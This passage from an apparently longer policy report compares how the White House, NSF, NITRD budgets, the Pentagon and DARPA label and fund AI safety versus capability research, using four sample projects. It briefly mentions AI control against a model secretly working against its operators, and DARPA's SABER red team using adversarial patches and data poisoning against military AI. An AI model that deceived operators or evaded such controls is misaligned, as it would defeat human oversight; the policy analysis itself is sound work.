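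The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The White House also withheld a voluntary framework for testing advanced models after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The lack of publication probably matters more to outside researchers than either name, because they need to read the test methods to build on them.

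The phrase "interpretability and control" has a clearer origin. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has consecutive headings called "Advance the Science of AI" and "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House wants research into new paradigms that "advance the capabilities of AI" under the first heading, and recommends a programme "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" under the second. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious technology projects for the Pentagon, would lead the programme in collaboration with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

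These two headings come closer to separating capability from safety than anything in the technology list, but the reason given for the second makes the distinction less clear. The reason is that engineers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, so they can't reliably predict what it will do, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. Breakthroughs would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential in high-stakes national security domains". On this view, interpretability is valuable because it lets the armed forces use AI for more things. *From AGI to ASI* similarly argues that safety problems hold capable systems back.

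ARI nonetheless treated the call for interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan, and counted it among the policies that increase oversight and reduce risk. CSET put more emphasis on the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security. The two descriptions are compatible, because a more predictable system is less likely to kill someone by accident and commanders are more likely to use it in a weapon.

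The older vocabulary remains in the parts of the plan about the government's own use of AI. The White House wants a standard on "AI Assurance" for the intelligence agencies and further work on the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" frameworks. Evaluations have their own heading, which mostly covers performance and reliability. Testing whether advanced models can help with weapons and cyberattacks appears much later, in the part on diplomacy and security rather than under the research headings.

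Two months later the new words entered budget guidance. Before each budget, the White House budget office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) send agencies a memorandum on which research to favour in their requests. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked for emphasis on "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and on "AI adversarial robustness, resilience, and security". The same sentence begins with advances in AI architecture and with high-performance techniques, so the memorandum doesn't keep the Action Plan's separation. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the paragraph on AI. The memorandum lists better evaluation methods as an additional priority, with reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples of what to measure.

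### Is the 2026 wording narrower, or more exact?

Much safety research that had an obvious place in the 2024 list has none in the 2026 list. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a poisoning clearly fell under "responsible use" in the 2024 list. In the 2026 list it could count as "AI security", but only if security includes protecting the public from a model's users as well as protecting the model from attackers. Auditing and documentation no longer have an entry. Research on accidents is also harder to place, because failures such as a camera not working in fog don't involve an attack.

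"Control" is also ambiguous. Among safety researchers, AI control usually means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, for example by monitoring its actions and limiting its access. Engineers use the word for keeping a machine on course, and soldiers use it for directing forces. In the Chinese magazine 环球杂志, the commentary *白宫不装了，一张“作战地图”曝光* (2026) calls the strategy a "battle map" in its title and reads the whole AI entry in a military sense. It treats perception, decision-making, swarms and robustness together as ways of turning foundation models into an advantage in combat. This goes further than the appendix, which doesn't explain its subfields. But the White House does name AI and autonomy as one of three priority areas for "battlefield dominance", which gives this reading some support.

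There is also a good case for naming interpretability and adversarial robustness instead of "trust". Officials had little basis for rejecting a proposal under the 2024 wording, because "trust" can be read as broadly as NIST's "trustworthiness". Interpretability and adversarial robustness are fields with their own methods and literature, so a reviewer can tell fairly quickly whether a proposal belongs to them. CADE's summary of the revision, *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security*, found greater emphasis on these subjects than before.

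The new wording also covers a danger that NIST's vocabulary describes poorly, that of a system secretly working against its operators. Interpretability might expose such a system, and control, in the researchers' sense, is meant to contain it. The terms "controllability" and "steerability" in the memorandum for 2027 suggest that officials had in mind directing AI systems, and not only troops. Another new subfield, "Autonomous agent identification and authentication", would help people establish which AI agent is acting, which is as useful for commerce as it is for safety.

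By specifying "adversarial" robustness, the White House listed the kind that did not improve with better models in the image tests by Ren and colleagues. There is no sign that it did so for this reason, and a concern with enemy interference explains the choice just as well.

The list omits the word "safety", but nothing in it excludes safety work, and an AI plan could bring the word back. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* discusses a similar omission, of models whose weights anyone can download. It notes that the subfields are only illustrations and that OSTP and the National Security Council still have to coordinate more detailed plans for the listed technologies. Even so, the omission of "safety" was probably not an oversight, because the word had already been dropped from the institute's name and was missing from the AI paragraph of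 the 2027 guidance.

The 2026 wording seems more exact about systems that attackers manipulate or that escape their operators' control, but it covers most other problems less fully, including ordinary accidents and misuse by customers.

### A critical subfield without a budget priority

The memorandum for fiscal year 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, came out on 21 July 2026, a few weeks before the new list. Kratsios and Vought (2026) treat AI mainly as a tool for other sciences. They ask agencies to support the Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Unlike the previous year's memorandum, this one doesn't mention AI interpretability, controllability or robustness. The word "control" occurs in passages on mathematics, engineering and running experiments, but not as a property that AI systems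 should have.

Kratsios and Vought explain the general approach by saying that the Genesis Mission should speed up science "[r]ather than crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". It is debatable whether interpretability is such a subfield. The leading AI companies pay for a lot of it, but they have less reason to pay for tools that let outsiders inspect their models. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Kratsios and Vought ask agencies to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to do on its own. An applicant could cite that request to defend an interpretability project, while a sceptical official could cite the sentence about private capital to turn it down.

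In August the White House described its strategy as consistent with this memorandum, explaining that the memorandum sets budget priorities while the strategy organises federal research in support of national security. "Interpretability and control" is therefore officially a critical subfield but is not named among the research priorities for 2028. A programme manager at DARPA can cite the list and the Action Plan, but an official at a civilian agency who wants to include interpretability in the 2028 budget request has much less to cite than a year earlier.

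Neither memorandum appropriates money. Under the 2028 memorandum, agencies are to consider the priorities "as appropriate" when they prepare their budget requests, and Congress then decides what to fund. The memorandum's one firm order required every agency with a research budget of at least $3 billion to submit an action plan within 90 days. These plans cover how agencies fund research, for example through prizes or faster grants, and Kratsios and Vought expressly exclude the budget priorities from them. The order therefore does not affect which kind of AI research agencies choose.

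### The four sample projects under the 2024 and 2026 lists

| Project | 2024 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | "Sensory perception and recognition", or the entry on safety and trust | "Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion" |
| Training on human preferences | The entry on safety and trust, or foundation models, or reinforcement learning | "Interpretability and control" if control includes steering a model; otherwise foundation models |
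| Interpretability tool | "AI assurance and assessment techniques", or the entry on safety and trust | "Interpretability and control" |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | "AI assurance and assessment techniques" | No close match; "AI security" is nearest |

In 2024 the camera team could describe its work as a perception project or a safety project, depending on the reader. In 2026 only the perception label fits well. The team loses little, because both labels were always inside a critical area. Of the four, it may even fit the 2028 budget guidance most easily, since that guidance makes robotics a national mission and calls for autonomous systems capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments".

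Preference training is harder to place. A reviewer who remembers "steerability" from the 2027 memorandum would probably count it as control, while another might see it as a routine step in building a commercial assistant and file it under foundation models. The choice has no consequence within the list, but it could matter a great deal if an agency copied only the phrase "interpretability and control" into a funding call.

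The interpretability tool gains the most because the 2026 list is the first to name its field. The entry describes a subject, not a use, so it covers research on a model's internals equally whether the goal is to find hidden faults or to make the model run faster.

The test suite, by contrast, clearly counted as assessment in 2024, but the 2026 list has no entry for measuring what a model can do. The White House does list the ability that the suite measures, naming "AI-enabled and autonomous cyber capabilities" under information management and cybersecurity as something in which the country should lead. A developer who trained a model on the suite to make it better at hacking would therefore fit the list more closely than the researchers who wrote the suite to find out whether the model was dangerous. Those researchers would do better to cite the Action Plan, which assigns CAISI to lead such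 tests.

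## The US science foundation programme that ruled out capability gains

The technology list leaves agencies free to fund capability and safety work side by side. In February 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) set a stricter rule in a call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them perform better. The call offered universities and non-profit organisations $20 million over two years for research on the safety of systems with machine-learning parts.

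Under that sentence, a proposal is out of scope if the gain in safety would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary performance measures that are "unrelated to safety". NSF's example of such a measure is accuracy on standard tasks. This is close to an effect test, but narrower than a ban on capability gains, because a team may raise a model's general performance by any amount if most of the safety benefit comes from something else.

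NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which kept out most work on jailbreaks and manipulated images. Judging by Ren and colleagues' later measurements, this ruled out some of the safety research that depends least on general capability.

### Who wanted the exclusion

NSF doesn't say why the sentence is in the call or who wrote it. The most likely source is the programme's private partners, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned total, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Funders worried about those risks have a reason not to pay for more capability. The call followed about a year of negotiation. AI safety researchers welcomed the sentence as a way to keep out work with large side effects on capability.

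However, NSF ran the review and chose the winners. The partners could observe the review and read anonymized reviewer comments, but they had no vote on the awards.

Another argument for the exclusion doesn't depend on fear of advanced AI. It appears in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organised for the programme's grantees and other researchers. Companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from, so safety is a good use of public funds. By the same reasoning, public funders can leave accuracy to companies, since customers already pay for it.

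### What NSF funded

NSF had planned nine awards a year but made eleven in the first round, worth $10.9 million. The last column below applies the exclusion to NSF's short published summaries. "Borderline" means the researchers also plan a system that learns, adapts or works better.

| Lead institutions | Work | Kind of system | Under the exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike the training data | Vision and large models | Admitted |
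| Princeton | Monitoring robots and intervening | Robots, cars | Admitted |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | New learning systems and stress tests | Power grids | Borderline |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Guarantees for reinforcement learning | None named | Admitted |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning within safety limits | Robots | Admitted |
| Harvard | Checks and fail-safes | Generative AI | Admitted |
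| Illinois, South Carolina | Adapting to unknown obstacles | Autonomous systems | Borderline |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Balancing safety risk against learning | Systems in unknown environments | Borderline |
| Virginia | Finding and repairing driving failures | Cars | Borderline |
| Nebraska, Augusta | Assessing safety | Autonomous vehicles | Admitted |
| UCLA, Illinois | Verifying and enforcing limits on output | Generative AI | Admitted |

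On this reading of the exclusion, seven projects are clearly eligible, four are in doubt and none is ruled out. Princeton's is the easiest to classify, because a monitor that stops a robot from doing harm doesn't make the robot better at its chores.

The Wisconsin project comes closest to the sample camera project. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a vision system that recognises cars, pedestrians and billboards, but labels an unknown object, apparently a train, as a billboard with 95% confidence. A system that detected that the object was unfamiliar could brake, even if it did no better on ordinary photographs. The part on large models is harder to judge. Li and Zhu point out that models which handle both images and text do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, and a method that simply improved their answers would raise capability.

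The Virginia project shows how much depends on the words "unrelated to safety". In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) use reinforcement learning to make the other cars in a driving simulator create rare and dangerous situations for the software under test. They then improve the software so that the same failure doesn't happen again. The result is better driving software, which any carmaker would want. But the number of crashes is a performance metric that is plainly related to safety, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The same will be true wherever one number measures both ordinary performance and safety.

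In the other three borderline cases, the researchers want systems to keep learning after release without becoming dangerous. GRASP Lab's *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, for example, describes how the second Pennsylvania project combines a design phase aimed at provable robustness to known uncertainties with automatic monitoring during use. A system that can learn safely after release will probably also be able to do more.

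Seven of the eleven projects (64%) concern robots, vehicles, power grids or similar physical systems. Counting the Michigan project, whose methods are common in control engineering, raises the share to 73%. Only two projects deal solely with generative AI.

The second round probably had a similar balance. *Science of Safe AI* reports that most investigators across both rounds came from control theory, from the study of computer-controlled physical systems, or from formal methods, which use mathematics to prove things about programs. CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* describes a second-round award to Georgia Tech for work that draws on control theory. Another award, which CPS-VO lists under George Mason University, pays for testing and repairing self-driving software in near-collisions. Because CPS-VO is a website for researchers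 on computer-controlled physical systems, its listings can't show how many second-round projects dealt with large models.

The exclusion is probably not the main cause of this tilt. NSF also required every applicant to define safety precisely and to back it with mathematical or experimental evidence. An engineer can specify that a small drone must never hit the ceiling, but it is much harder to specify what a chatbot must never say, since the same answer may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another. The requirement therefore favoured work on moving machines over work on the large models that presumably worried the private funders most.

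### How a reviewer could apply "primarily"

A test can give the word "primarily" a numerical meaning. Suppose a camera system misses 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians in fog, and a new training method reduces this to 4 while also raising accuracy on ordinary pictures. To measure how much of the benefit is "downstream", the team could improve the old method until it reaches the same ordinary accuracy, then test it in fog. If that system misses 5 pedestrians per 1,000, general improvement accounts for 5 of the 6 avoided misses, or 83%, and the project is out of scope. If it misses 9, the share is 17% and the project qualifies.

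Reviewers in 2023 had no results to use in this calculation, and NSF did not ask applicants to plan such a comparison. NSF also did not name a benchmark for general performance or limit how much of the safety benefit could come from general performance gains.

Reviewers judged each proposal on six criteria, none of which concerns capability. Two of them, scientific merit and benefits to society, apply to all NSF grants. The other four were the system's components, the rationale for its safety plan, the plan itself and how the team would validate it. NSF's examples of benefits to society include greater economic competitiveness, so a reviewer could count a capability gain in an applicant's favour.

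Applicants could also describe capability gains as safety work. NSF's examples of safety include robustness and "safe generalization in unseen domains", and a camera team could describe better recognition in fog as either. The public abstract of the Georgia Tech award repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the call about systems "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set", with "complex" in place of "high-stakes". This doesn't show that the project was capability work presented as safety, and NSF staff may have helped write the abstract, but a reviewer who looked only for the call's vocabulary would have found it there.

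### Why a rough rule may still help

A rule may affect who applies even if reviewers can't measure compliance with it. Writing a proposal takes weeks, and a team whose only idea is a more accurate model has little reason to apply to a programme that explicitly excludes such work. A team wrongly discouraged from applying could still try other NSF programmes. The exclusion also gave programme officers grounds to reject a strong proposal that had little to do with safety.

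The rest of the call made relabelling harder. Applicants had to state the conditions under which their safety claims would hold and explain how they would test them. NSF returned proposals without review if either section was missing. Larger projects, with budgets between $800,001 and $1.5 million, also had to include experiments on an actual system. If the camera team called its work "safe generalization", it would still have to state in which kinds of fog the system was safe and explain how it would test that claim.

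The first-round awards are consistent with this argument, since none of the eleven aims only to raise accuracy. They don't prove it, because NSF keeps its reviews confidential and a programme with "safe" in its title might have attracted the same proposals without the exclusion. The requirement for evidence probably affected selection more than the sentence about downstream effects, because reviewers could check whether a proposal had a validation plan and whether the plan made sense.

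### The four sample projects under the call

| Project | Under the exclusion | Under the rest of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Out, if the method is simply better recognition | Good fit, if the team can state when the system is safe |
| Training on human preferences | In, if the benefit is honesty or refusals; out, if it is general usefulness | Possible, but rigorous evidence is hard to provide |
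| Interpretability tool | In | Good fit |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | In | Probably out |

The camera team could improve its chances by training the system to recognise when it can't see well enough and slow the car, because the safety benefit would then no longer come from accuracy.

Preference training has some claim to fit the call because NSF lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviours that researchers should prevent, and the method was first meant to address that problem. But people's ratings of answers mix safety with usefulness, so they are hard to use as evidence of safety alone.

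NSF mentions "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" as a way to find unexpected behaviour, so the interpretability tool fits easily. But in the same sentence it also mentions changing that internal logic to improve performance. A team that used its tool this way would be doing something NSF had invited, but its work might still be excluded if the performance gain was what made the system safer.

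The test suite does not improve performance on any metric, but it would probably fail the programme's other requirements. NSF wanted both better design of safe systems and better ways of reasoning about their safety, and a suite that measures how much a model could help an attacker does not directly provide either.

### After the second deadline

The last deadline was 16 January 2024, and HigherGov, a grants listing site, gives 15 February as the archive date in *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). This looks like the routine end of a two-year programme rather than a cancellation. NSF names no successor on its archived programme page, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The two second-round awards described above run until September 2027.

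It is unclear whether any NSF call of 2025 or 2026 keeps the exclusion, but NSF has continued to fund related research through broader programmes. A $599,969 grant that began in September 2025 supports work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on what people's preferences between a system's outputs mean. NSF lists the grant, *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*, under "Robust Intelligence", a general AI programme. In the abstract of another NSF award, *Controlling Generative Models*, Cornell researchers expect both to advance AI safety and to "unlock new applications". Under the 2023 exclusion, a reviewer would have had to ask which of the two came first.

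NSF has also funded interpretability outside the safety programme. It gave Northeastern University $9 million for a platform that lets American researchers see the internal computations of large language models. The grant is nearly as large as the safety programme's whole first round.

### How the government counts its AI research

The main public accounts of federal AI research come from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates computing research across agencies. Readers can't use its annual budget supplement to work out total federal spending on AI safety research, and so can't use it to judge the relative size of the science foundation programme's $20 million.

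Agencies divide their computing research among twelve subject areas, one of which is AI. A project whose main subject is something else, such as robotics or medical data, goes under that other area in full. The agencies then report separately how much of the spending in the other eleven areas also supports AI. Adding this to the AI area gives the federal total, in millions of dollars, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May:

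| Fiscal year | AI area | AI-related part of other areas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| 2025, estimated | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| 2026, requested | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

The request for 2026 is about a third below the estimate for 2025. Part of the gap may close. The council explains that agencies tend to spend more on computing research than they first request, though it also cites a search for savings. For NSF alone, the combined figure falls from $890.1 million to $516.7 million. In fiscal year 2024, NSF planned to spend $10 million on the safety programme, less than 2% of the $550 million for its AI area.

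These tables can't be used to work out a figure for safety, because the council describes six focus areas within AI but gives no amount for any of them. The area closest to safety is "Security and resilience of AI systems", which covers interpretability, controllability and steerability, the same words as in the 2027 budget guidance. It also covers defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, which doesn't necessarily make any AI system safer. Other safety work is spread across different areas. Robustness is listed with perception and reasoning under next-generation research, the reduction of AI risks under human-AI collaboration, and testing under standards and evaluation.

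Some safety research falls outside the AI area. An agency could reasonably report a monitor for home robots under robotics, where the council uses the word "safety", mostly to mean physical safety. Only the part that the agency judged relevant to AI would count toward the federal AI total. That total also includes much research that has little to do with making AI safer or more capable in general. The National Institutes of Health accounts for more than half of the AI-related spending requested outside the AI area for 2026, mainly under data management and analysis.

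A better count would have to start from individual grants. Those from the 2023 programme are fairly easy to search for, because NSF told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES". But the Amherst and Cornell grants carry only the general programme's prefix, "RI", which also appears on grants unrelated to safety.

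## The Pentagon's "trusted AI" category

NSF excluded projects whose safety benefit came mainly from better performance, but the US Department of Defense made no such distinction. From February 2022 to November 2025, its list of critical technologies had one heading for AI, "Trusted AI and Autonomy", which covered everything from test methods to networks of uncrewed military vehicles.

### The lists of 2022 and 2025

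*USD(R&E) Technology Vision for an Era of Competition* (Shyu, 2022), a memorandum dated 1 February 2022, lists 14 critical technology areas. Heidi Shyu, then under secretary for research and engineering and the department's chief technology officer, put AI among the areas where companies were already active and the armed forces mainly had to adopt what existed. Her entry doesn't define "trusted". She describes trusted AI and trusted autonomous systems as "imperative to dominate future conflicts" and promises a focus on "evidence-based AI-assurance and enabling operational effectiveness". The category therefore has both assurance and effectiveness as aims, and she doesn't say which takes priority if they conflict.

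According to the research office, Emil Michael, who now holds the post, released a list of six areas on 17 November 2025. The office has used the abbreviation OUSW(R&E) since the department began calling itself the Department of War. The AI area is now "Applied Artificial Intelligence". In its one-page description, OUSW(R&E) (2025) calls AI the cornerstone of "decision superiority" and plans to embed it in command-and-control systems. The entry no longer uses the words "trusted", "assurance" or "autonomy".

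Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, explained the new list to a House subcommittee by saying that a list of fourteen had "made true prioritization impossible". This stated reason had nothing to do with trust. His main example of applied AI was GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department's staff access to commercial language models. An Army corps used it to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that had taken six to nine months. Michael reported the time and labour saved, but not how many errors the order contained.

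### What the department meant by "trusted"

Officials mostly used "trusted" for systems that commanders can rely on in combat. Kimberly Sablon, who directed the trusted AI area, said in OUSD(R&E)'s *The Importance of AI* (2024) that systems had to withstand enemy deception and work across different missions, in jungles as well as cities. They also had to understand a commander's intent and adapt when it changed. Johnson (2025), the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, gave three conditions: systems do what they are supposed to, don't do what they are not supposed to, and have the trust of the people who fight with them. His slides carry the motto "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

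Under this meaning, better performance is part of trust, because a drone that recognises vehicles correctly in more kinds of weather does more of what it is supposed to do. A summary of the department's ethical principles for AI by CDAO (2022), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, puts "safety, security, and effectiveness" under one principle, "Reliable". The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the military's operational tests measure a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. NIST's definition of trustworthiness also includes accuracy, but not lethality.

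One strand of the work does separate trust from performance. In 2023 the research office set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Trust is calibrated when operators rely on a system as much as its record justifies. Suppose a target-recognition system is right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in smoke. Teaching operators to ignore it in smoke would prevent mistakes without improving the software. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes an Army laboratory's assignment to develop standards for measuring such trust in AI-enabled weapons. Calibration fits awkwardly with Johnson's motto, because a well-calibrated operator will sometimes refuse to use the system.

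The department never fully settled on a meaning for "trusted AI". In September 2025, more than three years after Shyu's memorandum, *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) was still proposing a metric for trustworthiness on behalf of the research office's test directorate. *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) distinguished three rival definitions. Engineers would look for resistance to tampering and formal verification, lawyers would want explainability and a human in the loop, and operators would judge a system by whether they were willing to use it under pressure. Plummer, who works at the advocacy group ARI, wants the operators' definition to prevail. One of his questions for operators is whether a system fails gracefully or catastrophically, which is clearly a safety question. His others, about poor communications, mental workload and ease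 of integration, are much like those a product designer would ask.

### The money under the heading

For fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon requested $17.2 billion for science and technology. *FY25 DoD S&T Budget Priorities* (Shyu, 2024) assigns $4.9 billion of it, about 29%, to Trusted AI and Autonomy, the largest share of any area. An algorithm "in beta-testing" sorted the request and placed 98% of it in one critical area or another. Because the areas cover nearly everything, they are more a description of what the department was already funding than a way of choosing what to fund. The breakdown has no separate figure for assurance.

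The size of the category depends heavily on how officials count. A year earlier, the department requested $629 million for AI projects, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon cuts science and technology funding request*. The total science request fell by 3.4% between the two years, so real growth can hardly explain an eightfold increase in AI. The $4.9 billion is also more than the $4.2 billion that the National Science and Technology Council counted as AI research across the entire government for 2025. Presumably the algorithm included a lot of work on vehicles and weapons that other officials would classify elsewhere.

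It is hard to show that the change of name moved any money. Michael told the House that the six areas "mandate how the Department allocates its investments, talent and leadership". But McKenzie (2025), in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List*, quotes him as saying earlier that subjects left off the list would still have "effort and budget behind them". A spokesman added that the directors of the old areas would stay in the research office. The summary tables in the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) sort research by stage, not by critical area, so they don't show whether money moved between areas. In those tables, the request for applied research falls to $6.1 billion, from $7.9 billion the year before.

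Some AI funding is growing outside the research accounts. The department requested additional mandatory funds for AI and drones in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a procurement line that had received no money in earlier years. An Army official testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) that the Army plans to rely on commercial investment in autonomy. These changes suggest a move from research towards buying and using AI, which "applied" describes well. The department also issued three "AI-first" memoranda in January 2026, reviewed in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It would probably have made the same requests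 under the old heading.

### Three DARPA programmes

DARPA was working on assurance and robustness before Shyu wrote her list and has continued since Michael replaced it. The agency's programmes give a better idea of what the research produces than the headings do.

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy, a programme for vehicles that learn. Existing safety standards assume that a machine stops changing once in service and that a person operates it. The programme instead used "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as a provisional assurance of safety and correct function at design time, followed by monitoring and updating during use. Engineers first model the system mathematically and search for conditions in which it would fail. They then add a monitor that detects when the vehicle leaves the conditions covered by the analysis and switches it to a safer behaviour.

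DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports on three demonstrations after 18 months:

- A small test aircraft taxied along an airfield. When the monitor detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it, and when something obscured the camera, the aircraft stopped.
- On an Army off-road vehicle, researchers combined computer-checked safety proofs with a monitor. Their method for telling ground from obstacles also performed significantly better than a baseline system.
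- An undersea vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed with only basic guidance. It used much less time and energy, and did in one mission what would typically take several.

The aircraft became safer, the Army vehicle became safer and more capable, and the undersea vehicle mostly became more useful. DARPA presented all three as the same kind of success. A reviewer applying NSF's exclusion would probably have accepted the aircraft project and asked hard questions about the undersea vehicle.

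Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, or GARD, dealt with attackers who alter a system's inputs. DARPA (2019) introduced it with the example of a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 45 mph speed limit, and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". Defences at the time usually stopped only the attack they were designed for, so the researchers looked for defences against broad classes of attack. They also built a common testbed, a software toolbox and a dataset of deceptive patches, which DARPA's *GARD* offers to outside researchers.

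In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA's Matt Turek gave a different example, a sticker that makes a system mistake a tank for a school bus. By then DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The department requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to be finished. A defence against such stickers protects a school bus disguised as a tank, but it also helps a gunner find a tank disguised as a school bus. In the image tests by Ren and colleagues, resistance to this sort of attack did not rise with general accuracy, so GARD would do fairly well under an effect test. It still made weapons more usable, which is different from making AI more capable in general.

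The newest of the three, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is funding a "red team" that, according to DARPA's *SABER*, will try to fool or disable AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. Researchers have shown such attacks mostly in laboratories, so nobody knows how well they work in the field. The team will use physical patches, corrupted training data, hacking and electronic warfare, with varying amounts of inside knowledge about the systems it attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the company in February, three months after "trusted" disappeared from the list.

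SABER's scope is narrower than its title suggests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) requests assessments of vulnerability but excludes work on defence and on making the tested vehicles more robust, although their developers would get feedback. Ways of attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones were "certainly within scope". The programme therefore directly produces knowledge of weaknesses and tools for exploiting them. The tools could be used as weapons without further work, while any gain in safety depends on what the developers do with the feedback. DARPA also treats the programme as non-fundamental research and reviews papers before publication, so participants would generally lose the exclusion from export controls that protects most academic work.

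### Reliability and the decision to deploy

The Pentagon's usage has a serious defence. A weapon that confuses vehicles or leaves its assigned area may kill civilians or its own side, and documentation can't make up for that. Unreliable systems also need close supervision by operators who have other duties. In the aircraft demonstration, the machine was trustworthy because it stopped when it couldn't see. People who object to counting a chatbot's accuracy as safety may find that objection weaker for a missile.

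A system can be reliable for its user without being one that anyone should deploy. In comments to NIST, The Aerospace Corporation defined trusted AI as giving reasonable confidence that a system has met "user-defined objectives". A system can meet this definition whatever the objectives are. The corporation treated whether AI is appropriate for a given mission as a separate and more fundamental question.

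Reliability also affects how much people use a system. DARPA gave lack of assurance as a reason the armed forces were not adopting autonomous vehicles more widely. Suppose a targeting aid is wrong once in 100 uses and cautious commanders use it 200 times a year, so it makes 2 mistakes. If research cuts the error rate to 1 in 500 and commanders then use it 5,000 times a year, it makes 10. Whether this is worse depends on what would have happened in the other 4,800 cases. If soldiers would have made those decisions anyway and been wrong once in 250, the better system prevents about 11 mistakes a year overall. If the attacks would not have taken place without it, the research leads to 8 more mistakes a year.

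The question of whether a use is wise falls under another of the department's ethical principles, "Responsible", which requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgement over the development, deployment and use of AI. But that principle concerns staff conduct, and the research heading didn't depend on it, so a project could belong to Trusted AI and Autonomy without any finding that its intended use was wise.

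### The four sample projects under the two lists

The trusted AI office's slides, OUSD(R&E)'s *Cognitive Autonomy*, give a fuller idea of what the 2022 heading covered than Shyu's short entry does.

| Project | Trusted AI and Autonomy (2022) | Applied Artificial Intelligence (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Strong fit, as "trusted perception" | Fits, if a military system will use it soon |
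| Training on human preferences | Fits, as learning a commander's intent or "value alignment" | Fits as part of a military assistant |
| Interpretability tool | Fits, as evidence for assurance | No clear place, unless it helps to field a system |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Partial fit, under testing and red-teaming | No clear place as a safety measure |

The camera project is the strongest candidate under both lists, although it would have had difficulty qualifying under NSF's exclusion. Its capability gain is not a drawback under either list, and the method's possible use in a guided weapon would be an advantage.

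The effect of preference training depends on who rates the answers. Soldiers may prefer honest answers, as civilians do, but they may also mark down a model that refuses to help plan an attack. Preference training counts as safety work elsewhere because of the refusals it produces, but those refusals could make a model less trusted in the Pentagon's sense.

The new wording disadvantages the interpretability tool most, because finding hidden faults is assurance work and the 2025 entry is about use. DARPA could still support the tool, since Michael wants to leave long-term research to that agency.

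The office's red-teaming was meant to find weaknesses in the military's own systems, whereas the test suite measures what a model could do to others. A high score for breaking into a power company's network would worry a civilian developer, but a military buyer might see it as a reason to buy the model.

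## British funding for AI safety and the assurance industry

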